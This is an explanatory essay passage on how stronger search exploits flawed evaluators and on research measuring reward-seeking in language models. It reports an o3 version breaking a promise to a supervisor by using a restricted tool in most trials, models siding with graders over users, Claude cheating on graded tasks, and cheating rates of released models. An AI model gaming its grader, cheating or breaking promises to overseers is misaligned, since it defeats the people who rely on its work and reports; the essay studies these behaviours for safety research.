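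Reading a search's target also doesn't show what will score well on it. Some programs improved on a contest's public tests, which their evaluators measured, while getting worse on its private tests.

### What stronger search does to a flawed score

Suppose that the true quality of candidates varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the evaluator adds a random error of the same size. A loop generates some candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores about 4.6 but has a quality of only 2.3. The score overstates the winner's quality, but searching more candidates still tends to find a better one.

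Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. It scores 10, more than any of the others is likely to get, but its true quality is −5.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Winner's average quality without exploits | Winner's average quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.13 |
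| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.72 | −5.00 |

A team that tested this loop with 50 candidates would see the results improve, and 19 out of 20 searches would contain no exploit. With 1,000 candidates, most searches would end in an exploit, even though the network and the evaluator are the same in every row. The exploit's low probability usually keeps a weak search from finding it, much as a low prior can keep AlphaZero from finding a good move, but it doesn't prevent a stronger search from doing so.

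Researchers call this over-optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar case exactly, for a score that overrates two rare, poor outputs. As the number of samples rises towards 4,096, the true reward climbs to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. With a second score, whose largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

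Checking that a score usually agrees with the truth is therefore not enough. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives two outputs 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly and tends to rise with true quality across the model's ordinary output. But the rare output is the worst of the three and scores highest. It seldom appears in a single sample, but it appears at least once in 100 samples 87% of the time.

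How much search a learned evaluator can support depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study evaluators trained on $M$ comparisons, each of which records which of two answers is better. In their mathematical model, no method can raise average true quality by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

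Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the KL divergence from the model's ordinary output, the measure used earlier for best-of-$N$ sampling. More optimization raises $K$, but once $K$ passes the second term, the limit stops rising.

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is relevant, the second term is about 6.4. Best-of-$N$ sampling reaches that value at around 1,600 samples. The improvement is then limited to 3.6 standard deviations. Doubling that limit would take about 65 trillion comparisons, because the limit grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

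Aouad and colleagues also tested the general form of this law. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller models to predict its preferences. The formula fitted the results closely, and they recommend setting the amount of optimization according to the amount of data. Optimizing further risks the pattern Gao and colleagues found in 2023, in which true reward rose at first and then declined as optimization continued.

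*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if extreme scores are rare enough, best-of-$N$ sampling avoids the worst form of the problem, in which the score rises without limit while true quality doesn't improve. Under that condition, the reward grows at most as a power of $\log N$. This doesn't rule out the exploit in the table, which needed a score of only 10.

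These failures can occur without any intention, and not every high-scoring candidate is dangerous. An exploit in a circle-packing program may just be a rounding error that the evaluator didn't detect. Over-optimization becomes a reason to worry about AI risk when the loop can act in the world and something harmful scores well.

### Reward-seeking in language models

A network could also learn to aim simply for a high score from its grader, the automatic process that rates its outputs. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the designers want, a model that aims for the score behaves the same as one that does what the designers want. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research published a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

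In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other set reversed the preferences. The researchers considered the model reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behavior differed in the direction of their graders' supposed preferences. They used training rather than stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

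Comparing two copies also rules out the simpler explanation that documents about a coding style might make any model use it more, whoever was supposed to like it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method by training three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They report that, in tests on short programs, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

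They applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 coding tests. The differences changed comparatively little when the documents set users, developers and the law against each other without mentioning a grader. This suggests the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority.

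Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it learned from any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader would reward honesty changed its behaviour, which suggests that good behaviour in such a model may last only as long as the model expects a reward for it.

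The o3 result may not generalize. In a course project, the blogger vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Reward-seeking may also be confined to certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers presented the request as a task with a visible grader.

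Released models also get safety training, which these versions of o3 lacked. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Low rates are welcome, but we can't tell from them why a model didn't cheat. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when told that its grader and its user wanted different things, treated this as a test and sided with the user.

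Turner wrote in 2024 that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train a system that deliberately seeks to maximize reward. The o3 results make that claim hard to maintain, at least as a general reassurance. But he had excluded from it systems that people purposely train to act as agents. When a reader asked about long training on the outcomes of varied tasks, he agreed that such training could be a very bad idea.

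### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that training puts on a trait, because the debate about these pressures has relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

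*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and gives a simplified mathematical model of how this could happen. In each training environment, the AI can use a local trick or reason about what the grader wants. Suppose success with either approach adds one unit of skill at it in that environment. The local trick helps nowhere else, but reasoning about the grader also adds a tenth of a unit in every other environment. The two improve equally fast when there is one environment, but with 100, reasoning about the grader gains 10.9 units in each environment for every unit the local trick gains. Enough variety can therefore make reasoning about the grader dominant, even if the AI rarely does it at first.

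The argument is plausible, and the general rule about switching tools spread in a similar way in the puzzle game described earlier. But the result assumes that thinking about the grader improves performance and carries over to new tasks at least as well as local skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, and a commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over well without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favour whatever is generally useful, including honest competence, so the prediction depends on how often paying attention to the grader gets more reward than doing the task well.

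Even an AI confirmed to seek reward doesn't necessarily have a long-term plan against people. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such systems are easier to defend against than ones that secretly pursue a lasting goal, partly because each copy may care only about the reward for its own current actions. But it says they would still be an enormous danger if they became far more capable than people.

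### From a trained model to a search loop

None of these experiments tested whether putting a model inside a search loop gives it a goal. Højmark and colleagues measured tendencies that one model acquired in training. That training was also a search loop, but it changed the model's parameters. FunSearch left its language model's parameters fixed, so its results could not train the model to seek reward. AlphaZero trains its network on its results, but the network's only input is game positions, which give it no information about a grader to reason about.

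The experiments also don't show that adding search makes a reward-seeking model worse, though it could. The loop in the table was fairly safe with 50 candidates because only one proposal in 1,000 exploited the evaluator. If the model aimed its proposals at the evaluator's weaknesses and one in ten succeeded, the chance of at least one exploit among 50 candidates would rise from 5% to over 99%. Researchers could test whether real models would do this inside a loop, and how much safety training would reduce it, by running the same loop with early and late versions of one model.
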